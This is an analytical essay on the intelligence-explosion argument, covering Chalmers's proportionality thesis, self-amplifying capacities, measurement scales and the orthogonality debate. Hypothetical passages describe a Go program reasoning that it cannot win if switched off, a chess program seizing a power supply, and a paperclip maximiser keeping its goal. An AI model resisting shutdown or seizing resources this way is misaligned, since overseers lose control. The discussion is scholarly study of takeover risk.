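# The intelligence explosion argument restated without "intelligence": self-amplifying capacities and the proportionality thesis

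## The singularity argument and the objection that "intelligence" has no single meaning

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines that can design machines build successors better than themselves, the successors do the same, and the newest machines soon far surpass humans. Many writers call this the singularity, though some use that word more loosely for any technological change too fast to predict. If the idea is right, machines could go quickly from being about as able as people to being vastly more able. But saying that each machine is more intelligent than the last seems to require that intelligence be a single property that humans and machines of every design have in some amount.

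The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965, in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later quotations often omit this condition.

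Good's version takes only a few lines. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out the recursion in more detail. A machine that is better than humans at designing machines can design one more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. If humans designed this first machine, it is no more intelligent than the best machine they can design. So it can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same.

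Chalmers then fixes three terms. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far above that human as that human is above a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. Equivalence: people will build AI before long.
2. Extension: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Amplification: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

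These premises imply that AI++ will exist before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which Chalmers regards as conservative. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops a system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to continue. He deliberately defines the term narrowly because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity.

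He supports equivalence by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. He supports extension by arguing that people will probably build AI by a method they can improve. Programs and learning algorithms usually leave room for improvement. His example of a method that does not is sexual reproduction, since having better sex does not mean that the babies will be geniuses.

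### The induction from AI+ to AI++

The third premise describes the explosion itself, and Chalmers supports it by induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator (human or machine), and δ the difference in intelligence between them. One system counts as significantly more intelligent than another only if the difference is at least δ. Each AIₙ then creates AIₙ₊₁, which is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. Most of the steps are true by definition. The substantive step is that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can build one significantly more intelligent than any its creator can build.

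Start at the bottom. AI₁ exceeds AI₀ by δ, so by the substantive claim it can build something at least δ above anything AI₀ can build. AI₁ is one of the things AI₀ can build, since AI₀ built it. So AI₁ can build something at least δ above itself and, absent defeaters, it does. That system is AI₂, which stands to AI₁ as AI₁ stood to AI₀, and the step repeats. Writing I(x) for the intelligence of x:

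I(AIₙ) ≥ I(AI₀) + nδ

The right-hand side passes any fixed level once n is large enough. Someone might still doubt that equal steps, however many, add up to the distance between a human and AI++. Chalmers's answer is to treat δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. Then I(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × I(AI₀), and if humans are AI₀ and every generation is 1.1 times as intelligent as its creator, the 49th passes the mark. (All this presupposes a suitable measure, since rescaling the measure, for instance by taking logarithms, can make the same argument fail.)

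The substantive claim is an instance of what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Without it the induction stops at AI₁. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can converge on a limit. He is right about the arithmetic, since gains of 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on never total more than about 21 per cent. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers points out that his definitions exclude such a series, because δ is a fixed minimum for every step. This keeps the induction valid but gives the conclusion little support, because shrinking gains now count against the proportionality thesis instead. Chalmers accepts that the thesis is open to question and thinks the argument may depend on it. He was mildly disappointed that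 none of the 26 commentaries in a symposium on his paper focused on it.

A teacher in the audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody of Good's argument that shows how much it depends on the proportionality thesis. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would leave current education far behind. Yet if one teacher is 10 per cent better than another, their pupils may well not be 10 per cent better at teaching than the other's pupils, and Chalmers suspects that the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns in any case. Whether an argument of this form succeeds therefore depends largely on which property it is about.

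### The objection that no single intelligence exists

Chalmers defines his terms by comparing machines with humans and leaves intelligence itself largely undefined. He makes two stipulations about it, that only behaviour counts (so it does not matter here whether the machine really understands anything) and that extra speed alone does not count. In a piece published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, a writer complained about one of his talks, saying that Chalmers consistently refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++.

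Chalmers acknowledges that his argument assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that it can be compared between systems. He adopts a measure covering all systems as a simplification, then raises two doubts about the assumption. There may be many ways of evaluating a thinking system, none of which deserves to be called intelligence. Or the notion may work among humans but not beyond them, because abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines.

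In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad says that two contributors to the symposium, the psychiatrist Chris Nunn and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, doubted that the concept of general intelligence is cogent. According to Awret's *Introduction* to the symposium (2012), Nunn's reason is that what counts as information depends on context, which complicates any attempt to define intelligence better. Prinz may have raised the doubt only in passing, since both Awret and Chalmers describe his commentary as about whether we are already simulated beings and whether humanity is doomed.

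The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues more bluntly, in an essay that The New Atlantis summarised, that intelligence has more than one dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues more carefully that AI systems are likely to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, and even to pair real insight with errors that few people would make. It treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, and holds that any way of reducing it to one number is arbitrary.

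Kelly's version looks too strong, because "smarter than humans" can mean something. If one system is better at proving theorems and another is better at telling whether a stranger is lying, which is more intelligent depends on how much weight each skill gets, and nobody has supplied the weights. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, which is how Good defined his ultraintelligent machine, is more intelligent than they are on any weighting. But Good gives no reason to expect that the second machine will surpass the first at everything, and "at least δ more" has no meaning if we can only compare machines by whether one is better at everything.

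In his 2012 replies to critics, Chalmers leaves this gap open because he does not insist on a particular meaning of "intelligence". The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, and he answers that one can equate intelligence with understanding and run the same argument. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that a human point of view will distort any measure humans devise, and Chalmers replies that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about. He is stricter with Selmer Bringsjord, who tied levels of intelligence to classes in the theory of computation and argued that a machine in one class can never create a machine in the next. Chalmers answers that if humans are ordinary computing systems, then mice and Einstein belong to the same class, so the class is a poor guide to intelligence.

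The answer to Bringsjord seems right, but the answer to Dennett is incomplete. Measuring something people care about makes the conclusion important, but it gives no reason to believe that the proportionality thesis holds for that measure. The same problem arises if the measure is understanding, because someone still has to argue that systems that understand more can build systems that understand even more. Thorstad, who rejects the singularity hypothesis on other grounds, grants the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument. But even he asks for a definition when the claimed increases are large, such as the claim that the intelligence of artificial agents grew by a factor of thirty-three million in fifty years.

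### The objection that the word changes meaning

A second objection survives even if the concept is in good order. The word may mean one thing in one premise and something else in the next. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, bring this charge against a longer argument, in which the explosion is only the first half. The second half is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in 2012: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A machine could be brilliant and want nothing except paperclips. Their reconstruction runs:

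1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it (the singularity claim).
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, that is, a risk of human extinction.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. In the first premise, they say, it means general intelligence, as when Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. The conclusion does not follow if the word changes meaning between the premises, so they try each meaning in both.

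If "intelligence" means general intelligence, Müller and Cannon think orthogonality needs substantial new support. Humans can reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and revise them, so a system that far exceeds humans in every domain should be able to do so too. If it means instrumental intelligence, game-playing programs such as AlphaZero already have it to a superhuman degree, and they threaten nobody because they have no information about anything outside the board. In the frightening stories, a chess computer works out that it would win more often if it controlled the electricity supply. To do that, it has to consider what is relevant beyond the game itself. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do this would not also consider whether winning is worth it. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but never "some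 things are more important than me winning at Go", and they call the line between the two arbitrary.

Within months, the mathematician Olle Häggström argued in reply, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. His superintelligent machine can reflect on its final goal but rarely has a reason to change it. If a paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it can judge "better" only by the number of paperclips. Switching goals would nearly always mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has. Häggström allows for unusual exceptions, such as a stronger machine that offers a huge number of paperclips in return for the switch and threatens to destroy paperclips otherwise.

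In the case of the Go program, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from accepting it. A superintelligent system can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence keeps it from believing so. If "better" means "more games won" to the program, then "keeping a promise is better than not keeping it, everything else being equal" is false in that sense, and the program will reject it for the same reason. This reply would fail if "better" had an objective meaning that motivated any sufficiently intelligent agent. For that to be so, there must be objective moral truths, a clever enough agent must be able to discover them, and discovering them must compel it to act on them. Each of these claims is contested, and Häggström doubts that all three hold. He concedes that his defence is a little circular, because it assumes stable final goals, which the three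 claims together would rule out. He concludes that the possibility that all three hold lowers the risk without removing it.

Häggström has the stronger argument on the narrow charge. Bostrom claims only that the combinations are possible, and a machine that reflects on its goal and keeps it is one of them. Müller and Cannon read his thesis as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, which is a much stronger claim. But Häggström gives "intelligence" a single meaning by making that meaning very broad. He proposes to treat all intelligence as instrumental, and in a footnote he calls it multidimensional and says that increasing it means raising it along one or more dimensions without lowering it on any other. This is the "ahead on all counts" comparison again. It can show that one system is more intelligent than another but not by how much, so it doesn't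 provide the quantities that the proportionality thesis needs. The AlphaZero example also keeps some of its force, because skill at finding good moves in Go and skill at gaining control of power stations both count as instrumental intelligence, but sharing that label doesn't make one grow with the other.

The argument therefore needs something narrower than intelligence on either definition. Repairing it requires naming capacities specific enough that one can say which of two systems has more, such as the ability to write working programs, and meaning the same capacities in every premise and in the conclusion. Chalmers attempts this later in the 2010 paper by replacing "intelligence" with two capacities, one that amplifies itself and one that people care about. This version needs an extra premise that the second capacity rises with the first, because showing that programming ability will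 explode does not by itself show anything about the ability to do science or to take over the world.

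## The argument restated in terms of a self-amplifying capacity

Chalmers calls his repaired argument "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". In place of intelligence he uses cognitive capacities, which are specific abilities, such as programming, that allow a comparison between one system and another. He makes three assumptions:

1. Some capacity G amplifies itself. If one system has more G than another, it is better, by at least the same proportion, at creating systems with G.
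2. People can create systems with more G than people have.
3. People care about some capacity H, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

If all three are true then, absent defeaters, G will explode and H will explode with it. In the original argument, intelligence was both G and H. Chalmers suggests programming ability for G and some specific reasoning ability for H. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that people can write programs that program better than people do, that those programs could write better ones in turn, and that reasoning would improve along with programming. (Whether programming really amplifies itself is a question for evidence. The letter G also has nothing to do with the g of intelligence testing.)

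Separating G from H matters because few of the capacities people care about look self-amplifying. Chalmers mentions scientific and philosophical ability, the ability to build weapons, take over the world or make it peaceful, and the capacity for happiness. Being very happy doesn't make a system good at creating happy systems, so happiness can explode only if it rises with some self-amplifying capacity. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness, but thinks neither is obvious.

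### The definitions

The formal version begins with a parameter, which is a function that gives every cognitive system a positive real number. A parameter measures a capacity if it gives a higher number to one system than to another exactly when the first has more of the capacity. Chalmers adds that one might also require the size of the number to correspond to the degree of the capacity. He presents this as optional, but everything that follows uses ratios, so the argument needs a scale on which ratios mean something. The remaining definitions are these:

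- *Strict tracking.* G strictly tracks H among systems of some class if, whenever G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). If one system has twice as much G as another, it has at least twice as much H.
- *Loose tracking.* G loosely tracks H if for every level y there is a level x such that all systems with G above x have H above y. Pick any amount of H, and enough G guarantees it. There must also be possible systems with that much G, or the condition would be empty.
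- *G′.* G′(x) is the highest value of G among the systems that x has the capacity to create. If the best programmer that a laboratory can build scores 12, then the laboratory's G′ is 12, whatever its own score.
- *Downstream.* A system is downstream from x if a chain of creation leads from x to it and G rises at every link.
- *Self-amplifying parameter.* G is self-amplifying relative to x if G′(x) > G(x) and G strictly tracks G′ among systems downstream from x.

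The last definition is easier to grasp in terms of the ratio G′(x)/G(x), which we can call the margin of x. It measures how many times better than itself, in terms of G, a system x can build. G strictly tracks G′ exactly when the margin never falls as G rises. So G is self-amplifying relative to us if our own margin is above 1 and no later system in the sequence has a smaller margin than a less capable predecessor.

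The premises of the restated argument are that G is a self-amplifying parameter relative to us and that G loosely tracks H downstream from us. The conclusion is that, absent defeaters, there will be systems whose G and H far exceed human levels, which Chalmers writes as G++ and H++.

### The proof

Let AI₀ be us.

1. Since G′(AI₀) > G(AI₀), we can create a system AI₁ with more G than we have. Let δ be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1.
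2. AI₁ has δ times our G. By strict tracking, G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀).
3. We created AI₁, so the best we can create is at least as good as AI₁. That is, G′(AI₀) ≥ G(AI₁). Putting this into step 2 gives G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G(AI₁).
4. So AI₁ can create a system AI₂ with G(AI₂) ≥ δ × G(AI₁) and, absent defeaters, it does.
5. AI₂ now exceeds AI₁ by at least the factor by which AI₁ exceeded us, so the same reasoning applies again, and again after that. For every n, G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀).
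6. Because δ is greater than 1, δⁿ eventually passes any number. By loose tracking, any level of H has a level of G that guarantees it, and some generation passes that level of G.

The proof is valid, although Chalmers leaves step 3 unstated and step 2 works only if "downstream from us" includes us as the start of the chain.

If δ is 1.1, a 100-fold rise takes 49 generations, as in the original argument. Chalmers considers a case in which a 100-fold rise in H requires a 1,000-fold rise in G, and at the same δ that takes 73 generations. The number depends heavily on δ:

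| Increase in G per generation | Generations for a 100-fold rise | Generations for a 1,000-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 463 | 695 |
| 10% | 49 | 73 |
| 50% | 12 | 18 |
| 100% | 7 | 10 |

The two premises don't determine how long each of these generations lasts. To conclude that AI++ follows "soon after" AI+, Chalmers adds a premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains. He also describes an extreme case in which each machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. In calendar time, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into four years. If the machines never got faster, the 49 generations would take 98 years.

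In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord treats the length of a generation as a neglected parameter. He shows that if generations have a fixed length, capability cannot become infinite by a finite date, however fast the improvements grow. It can if the length shrinks towards zero quickly enough, even when each generation adds only the same fixed amount. The theorem about G is therefore more modest than the word "explosion" suggests, since with a constant δ and generations of constant length, G grows only exponentially.

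### Weaker assumptions that would still do

Chalmers lists several ways to weaken the premises. The tracking relations don't have to hold for every possible system. One type is enough, provided that among systems of that type G strictly tracks the ability to create further systems of the same type with G, and also loosely tracks H. A critic who finds some machines that program brilliantly and reason badly has therefore not refuted the argument, because the chain might consist of other machines. But the type has to breed true. Suppose that programming and reasoning rise together only in emulations of human brains. Then every generation must be a brain emulation that can build a better brain emulation, and the chain ends if the best emulations can only build something else. (Chalmers himself doubts that emulation alone leads beyond human level, since a more accurate copy of a brain is not a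 cleverer one.)

It is also enough for G to track H′, the capacity to create systems that have H, rather than H itself. For example, there is little reason to expect good designers to be happy, but it is somewhat more plausible that they would be good at designing happy systems. Such systems might appear in the main line of descent or as offshoots from it. Chalmers mentions in passing that the designers would have to choose to build them, whereas if G tracked H directly, H would arrive whether or not anyone wanted it. This matters when H is dangerous, because H can arise unintentionally only through the direct link. H′ just gives the means to someone who already wants H.

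A third weakening lets G and H amplify each other. For example, better programmers might soon run out of ideas to program if they knew no more science than their creators, and better scientists might be unable to build anything if they couldn't program. Neither capacity would amplify itself by itself, but Chalmers needs only that high values of both lead to significantly higher values of each.

Finally, the argument still works if self-amplification stops after reaching G++. If G++ means 100 times the human level, the premises only have to hold for 49 generations at δ = 1.1. This is probably the most useful of the weakenings, because hardly anyone believes that a real capacity can grow without limit. It also replaces a claim about unlimited growth with one about a finite amount of improvement, for which there could be evidence.

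The starting point can also change, because the definition makes G self-amplifying relative to some system x. Chalmers notes that x could be a program well below human level, as long as it can produce something better than itself and the rest of the chain follows. He adds that humans are the clearest example of a system with this capacity, and that it is not obvious that any less intelligent systems have it.

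### Three classes of obstacle

Chalmers condenses the argument to "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity" and sorts the ways it could fail under the same three headings.

Structural obstacles would prevent any interesting capacity from amplifying itself. We might be near the upper limit of what is possible, so that the margin can't stay above 1 for long. We might be below the takeoff point, unable to build anything better than ourselves even though better systems are possible. Or returns might diminish, with the margin starting above 1 but shrinking from one generation to the next. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper bound, and that people are probably at a takeoff point for abilities such as programming. Gradual improvement might also get stuck at a design that no small change improves. Chalmers replies that a design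 can be changed in enormously many directions, and that designers can jump to a promising region some distance away.

He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. His reply is that a 10 per cent increase in the relevant capacities would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to an increase of well over 10 per cent in the next generation. As an illustration, Chalmers contrasts Alan Turing with an average human. They differ relatively little in design capacity, yet one designed a computer and the other designs nothing of importance. This example is weaker than it looks. It shows that a small difference between designers can make a large difference to what they design, but strict tracking is about how well the designs can themselves design, and Turing's computer was no better than Turing at designing computers. (Research on how much effort each further improvement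 costs bears more directly on diminishing returns.)

A correlation obstacle occurs when G explodes but no interesting capacity increases with it. For example, machines might become ever better at programming without getting better at solving scientific or social problems, waging war, or making peace. Chalmers calls the extent of correlation an open question, but he suspects there will be enough to make any explosion interesting, mainly because design ability should correlate with H′ even where it does not correlate with H.

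At a seminar on the paper, the philosopher Ned Block raised a worry that falls partly under each of these headings. Richard Brown reports in *The Singularity, Again* that Block suggested human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that won't explode. Brown thinks Chalmers has an adequate response. The restated argument partly avoids the worry, because a single self-amplifying trick would satisfy the premise about G. But if the tricks are independent, that trick would explode without the others, and Block's worry becomes a correlation obstacle.

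Manifestation obstacles are defeaters, which can be situational (disasters and shortages) or motivational (a general reluctance to build AI+, or active attempts to prevent it). Machines might be reluctant too, either because people designed them to be or because they see that creating successors is not in their interests. Chalmers considers manifestation obstacles the most serious of the three classes and motivational defeaters the most likely defeaters. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not attempt it, for fear that a foreign power would build AI+ first. Chalmers grants defenders of the singularity that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create greater AI+ is enough to overcome any reluctance, provided it is the first AI+. If others exist before it, they may be able to keep it under control.

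### Proportionality inside the definition

Chalmers's proof depends on the premise that G is self-amplifying, though it can look as if the explosion follows from a definition. That premise combines two claims. One is that we can build something with more G than we have. The other is that G strictly tracks G′, which is the proportionality thesis with "G" in place of "intelligence", so the proof still assumes that thesis.

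Readers can also easily accept the thesis by accident, because the informal case for it supports only a weaker claim. Chalmers says that machines that program better will in turn be able to build machines that program better. Even if this is always true, so that more G always means more G′ and every system can build one better than itself, G may never double. Suppose human G is 1 and each system's best creation lies halfway between its own level and 2, so that G′ = (G + 2)/2. The generations after us then score 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, always improving but never reaching 2, so there is no explosion. Our margin is 1.5, AI₁'s is about 1.17, and later margins fall towards 1.

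The AI researcher Toby Walsh made a related objection, that arguments for a singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve one's intelligence at it. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy responds with Chalmers's induction, but notes that it assumes the proportionality thesis. The induction cannot settle the matter, because it assumes the connection that Walsh doubts. The restated argument at least avoids the confusion, since it defines G and G′ separately and makes the link between them an explicit premise.

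Still, the restatement helps, because the argument no longer needs proportionality to hold for intelligence, a term whose meaning is unclear. Proportionality now has to hold for at least one capacity, and people can look for one. A 2012 post on the blog *Philosophical Disquisitions*, *The Singularity - Overview and Framework*, seems right to call the dispute over general intelligence a "red herring" for this reason. The post also seems right that the argument relies crucially on the existence of self-amplifying capacities and on the absence of limits to intelligence and resources.

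The conclusion also doesn't need strict tracking. If our margin were 2 and all later margins were 1.2, strict tracking would fail at once, but G would still grow by 20 per cent per generation forever. G could even grow without limit while the margins shrink towards 1. Suppose every generation adds a tenth of the human level, so that G goes 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and so on. The percentage gains fall (10, then 9.1, then 8.3), yet G eventually passes every level. It takes 990 generations to reach 100, instead of the 49 it would take at a constant 10 per cent. So evidence that percentage gains shrink refutes the premise as Chalmers states it, but whether it refutes the explosion depends on how fast they shrink.

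### What loose tracking demands of H

The correlation premise has a similar gap between its informal and formal versions. Informally, Chalmers asks only that large enough increases in G can always produce some small increase in H. This holds if H = 2 − 1/G, since H rises whenever G does, but H never reaches 2. The formal definition excludes this case because it requires that enough G takes H past every level. If the argument needs only a finite number of generations, H can have a ceiling, provided it is not below the level that counts as H++.

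Some abilities clearly have a ceiling. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, and a system cannot improve on perfect play however good it becomes at programming. For other abilities, such as persuading people or forecasting elections, nobody knows where the ceiling is, and it may depend more on people and elections than on the system. A critic can therefore accept the explosion in G and still deny that a particular ability H will increase much.

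Even with no ceiling, loose tracking does not determine how quickly H rises. Suppose that G and H are both 1 for humans, and that H goes up by 1 every time G goes up tenfold. This satisfies the definition of loose tracking, but a 100-fold rise in H then requires G to reach 10⁹⁹, which takes 2,392 generations at δ = 1.1. Chalmers writes that H will "explode" with G, but the proof shows only that H eventually passes any given level. For H to explode as G does, the two would need a stronger link, such as strict tracking.

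### Why G′ needs a budget

G′(x) is the highest G among the systems that x has the capacity to create, so its value depends on what counts as creating. Suppose that a system also creates whatever its creations create. If AI₀ builds AI₁ and AI₁ builds AI₂, then AI₀ has created AI₂ as well. AI₀ can therefore create anything that AI₁ can create, so G′(AI₀) ≥ G′(AI₁). But strict tracking requires G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀), and since δ is greater than 1, the two inequalities cannot both be true. If the chain never ends, there is no highest value and G′(AI₀) does not exist. On this reading, an explosion would make the premise false, because each system would count as the creator of everything its successors built.

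So G′ has to cover only what a system can create directly, which is something like what Nick Bostrom calls "direct reach" in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to one of the book's chapters, Bostrom distinguishes minds that are superior in speed, in numbers or in quality. These kinds of mind differ in direct reach because each is especially good at different tasks, but they have the same "indirect reach" because each could eventually lead to the others.

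In a footnote, Chalmers says that evolution might count as a case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, but he sets it aside because he has a more direct mechanism in mind. This mechanism can still involve outside help, since his 2012 reply to Bringsjord allows an AI to create a machine by producing outputs that set off external physical processes, which then assemble it. That seems reasonable, because engineers who use a factory still design what it makes. A definition of direct creation should therefore exclude only intermediaries that do the designing.

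G′(x) must mean the highest G that x can create directly within a fixed amount of time and resources. With unlimited time and materials, a person could write out every possible program in order of length and test each one. They would eventually write any program that AI₁ could, without an intermediary. The person's G′ would then be as high as AI₁'s, and strict tracking would fail again.

Chalmers does not set a budget. He takes a capacity to be something a system will exercise if it is sufficiently motivated and circumstances are reasonably favourable. In another footnote, he observes that a shortage of resources could count either as an unfavourable circumstance or as a sign that the capacity was never there, and says that the choice will not matter much for his purposes. But it does matter for the proof. Suppose AI₁ cost a billion dollars, AI₂ will cost ten billion, and every later generation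 will cost ten times as much as the one before. If a shortage of money is a defeater, the premise can still be true, but the conclusion is only that G would explode if money were unlimited, which is not very interesting. If money belongs in the budget, AI₁ may be unable to build anything better than itself for a billion dollars, in which case the premise is false.

The budget must also be large enough for the first step. No individual can build a better programmer than themselves in a week, so on that budget G′(AI₀) is below G(AI₀) and the first step fails. If the budget is ten years of work by a whole research field, people may well succeed, but AI₁ then needs the same amount of work to build AI₂. Unless AI₁ and its successors work faster than people or in larger numbers, each generation could take another ten years, and 49 generations would take 490. If the budget is set in months, a faster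 system can do more within it, so extra speed raises G′ even if G stays the same. Setting the budget in computational steps removes this effect, which fits Chalmers's rule that extra speed alone does not count as intelligence.

### The complaint that G and H are unspecified

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers speak in New York in 2009, said that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ and AI++. On his blog, Pigliucci also criticized an early version of the restatement. According to him, Chalmers brushed aside questions about the meaning of intelligence by saying that his argument needed only a quantity G. Pigliucci objected that Chalmers didn't specify G, the cognitive capacities he associated with it, or the mathematical function supposed to connect them. Chalmers had conceded that more work was necessary.

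The complaint was fair at the time. The New Atlantis's notes on another of Chalmers's 2009 talks show that he was already arguing that a singularity requires self-amplifying intelligence, but they contain none of the definitions. Brown, who was at the New York talk, defended Chalmers against a different charge, Pigliucci's claim that the argument extrapolates from the growth of computing power. Brown replied that it starts instead from the fact that blind evolution produced human intelligence. He is right, but his reply doesn't help with G.

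The formal version of 2010 answers part of the complaint. It defines what it means for a number to measure a capacity, and it replaces the vague mapping with two exact conditions, strict and loose tracking. The argument is meant to work for any pair G and H that meets the conditions, so leaving them open is not a fault in itself. But Chalmers names programming and reasoning only as plausible examples. He gives no units for either, no function from one to the other and no evidence that the pair meets the conditions. Filling the gap would require a more specific claim, for example that a system twice as good at programming as another can, with the same computing power and number of steps, build a programmer at least twice as good as any the other can build. Researchers could test that claim if they first defined "twice as good" at programming.

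## Whether comparing successive generations needs a common scale

"Twice as good" has a meaning only on some kinds of scale. In "On the Theory of Scales of Measurement" (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing information. Three of his types matter here:

| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Comparisons that have a meaning | Example |
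|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Which is more | Finishing places in a race |
| Interval | A new zero and a new unit | Which is more, and which of two differences is larger | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | A new unit only | All of these, and how many times more | Length, or temperature in kelvins |

The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30, but water at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as water at 10, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water. Strict tracking compares ratios, so it needs a ratio scale (the bottom row of the table). Knowing that each machine is a better programmer than its creator only lets us rank the machines (the top row).

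*Foundations of Measurement* (first volume 1971), by David Krantz and colleagues, sets out the conditions things must meet before each kind of numerical scale can represent them. Length has a ratio scale because we can lay rods end to end. Two one-metre rods match one two-metre rod, so "twice as long" describes a fact about the rods. Nobody has an equally good way to add programmers together. Two copies of a mediocre programmer may write twice as much code, but they don't add up to one programmer who can solve harder problems.

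### The same machines on different scales

Suppose that G is 1 for humans and that every generation has 1.1 times the G of its creator. G/(1 + G) is a fairly natural alternative scale. If G is the odds that a system solves a typical problem on some test, with humans succeeding as often as they fail, then G/(1 + G) is the share of the problems it solves. The table also includes a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold rise in G adds 1.

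| Generation | G | 1 + log₁₀ G | G/(1 + G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1st | 1.1 | 1.041 | 0.524 |
| 2nd | 1.21 | 1.083 | 0.548 |
| 10th | 2.59 | 1.414 | 0.722 |
| 49th | 106.7 | 3.028 | 0.991 |

The systems fall in the same order on all three scales. On the original scale, every system can build one 1.1 times as good, so strict tracking holds. On the last scale, humans can build a system 4.8 per cent better than themselves, but the 49th generation can improve on itself by less than 0.1 per cent, so strict tracking fails. No generation reaches 1, which is only twice the human score, so a machine at 100 times the human level is impossible on that scale. The logarithmic scale has no upper limit, but percentage gains still shrink, so strict tracking fails there too.

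Changing the scale can also make any endless rising series grow at a constant rate. If we give its nth member the number 1.1ⁿ, the series grows by 10 per cent a step. Take the earlier series 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, which never reaches 2. If we replace G with 1/(2 − G), the same machines score 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. On this scale every system can build one twice as good as itself, so the proportionality thesis is true of them.

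We can construct a similar scale whenever every system can build one better than itself, better systems can always build better ones, and the levels of ability have no gaps. We assign numbers from 1 to 1.1, in order of ability, to the systems between humans and the best system humans can build. Then we give each system's best creation 1.1 times that system's number, and continue up the chain. Strict tracking holds on the resulting scale. So if a defender of the argument may choose the scale freely, the proportionality thesis amounts to little more than the claim that each generation can improve on itself.

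Relabelling the scale can make proportionality hold, but the correlation premise must then hold on the new scale too. In the series that doubles after relabelling, every machine is still worse than a machine at level 2 on the old scale. Suppose that a machine at level 2 would have five times the human ability to do science, and that a better machine is never a worse scientist. Then no machine in the series has more than five times the human ability, however large relabelling makes its G. Relabelling therefore moves the obstacle from proportionality to loose tracking.

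Rescaling can make Chalmers's argument fail, so he restricts it to measures that match intuitive ones closely enough for the conclusion to capture what people mean by AI far above human level. When he treats δ as a ratio, he adds that the required multiple of human intelligence must be large enough to reasonably count as superintelligence.

The first of these stipulations probably relies too heavily on intuition. Most people would rank a mouse below an average human and an average human below Einstein, but few have any view on whether the second gap is a tenth of the first or a thousandth. Even Chalmers's definition of AI++, as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse, can be read in two ways. If a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human 100, an equal difference puts AI++ at 199, while an equal ratio puts it at 10,000. At 10 per cent a generation, the machines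 need 8 generations to reach the first score and 49 to reach the second. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter took up this problem in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, his contribution to the symposium, where he discusses what it could mean for intelligence to explode, an issue he says Chalmers had not addressed.

The second stipulation is more useful because it ties the number to something we could recognise without the number. If we care about whether a machine counts as superintelligent, we can describe what such a machine would do and ask whether the chain ever produces a machine that does it.

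### What survives on order alone

A version of the argument that uses no ratios would need these premises:

1. "Better at G than" is transitive: if one system is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
2. Each generation can build one better than itself and, absent defeaters, does so.
3. After finitely many generations, some system is good enough at G to guarantee a particular achievement in H, such as designing a working cure for a disease that no human researcher has been able to cure.

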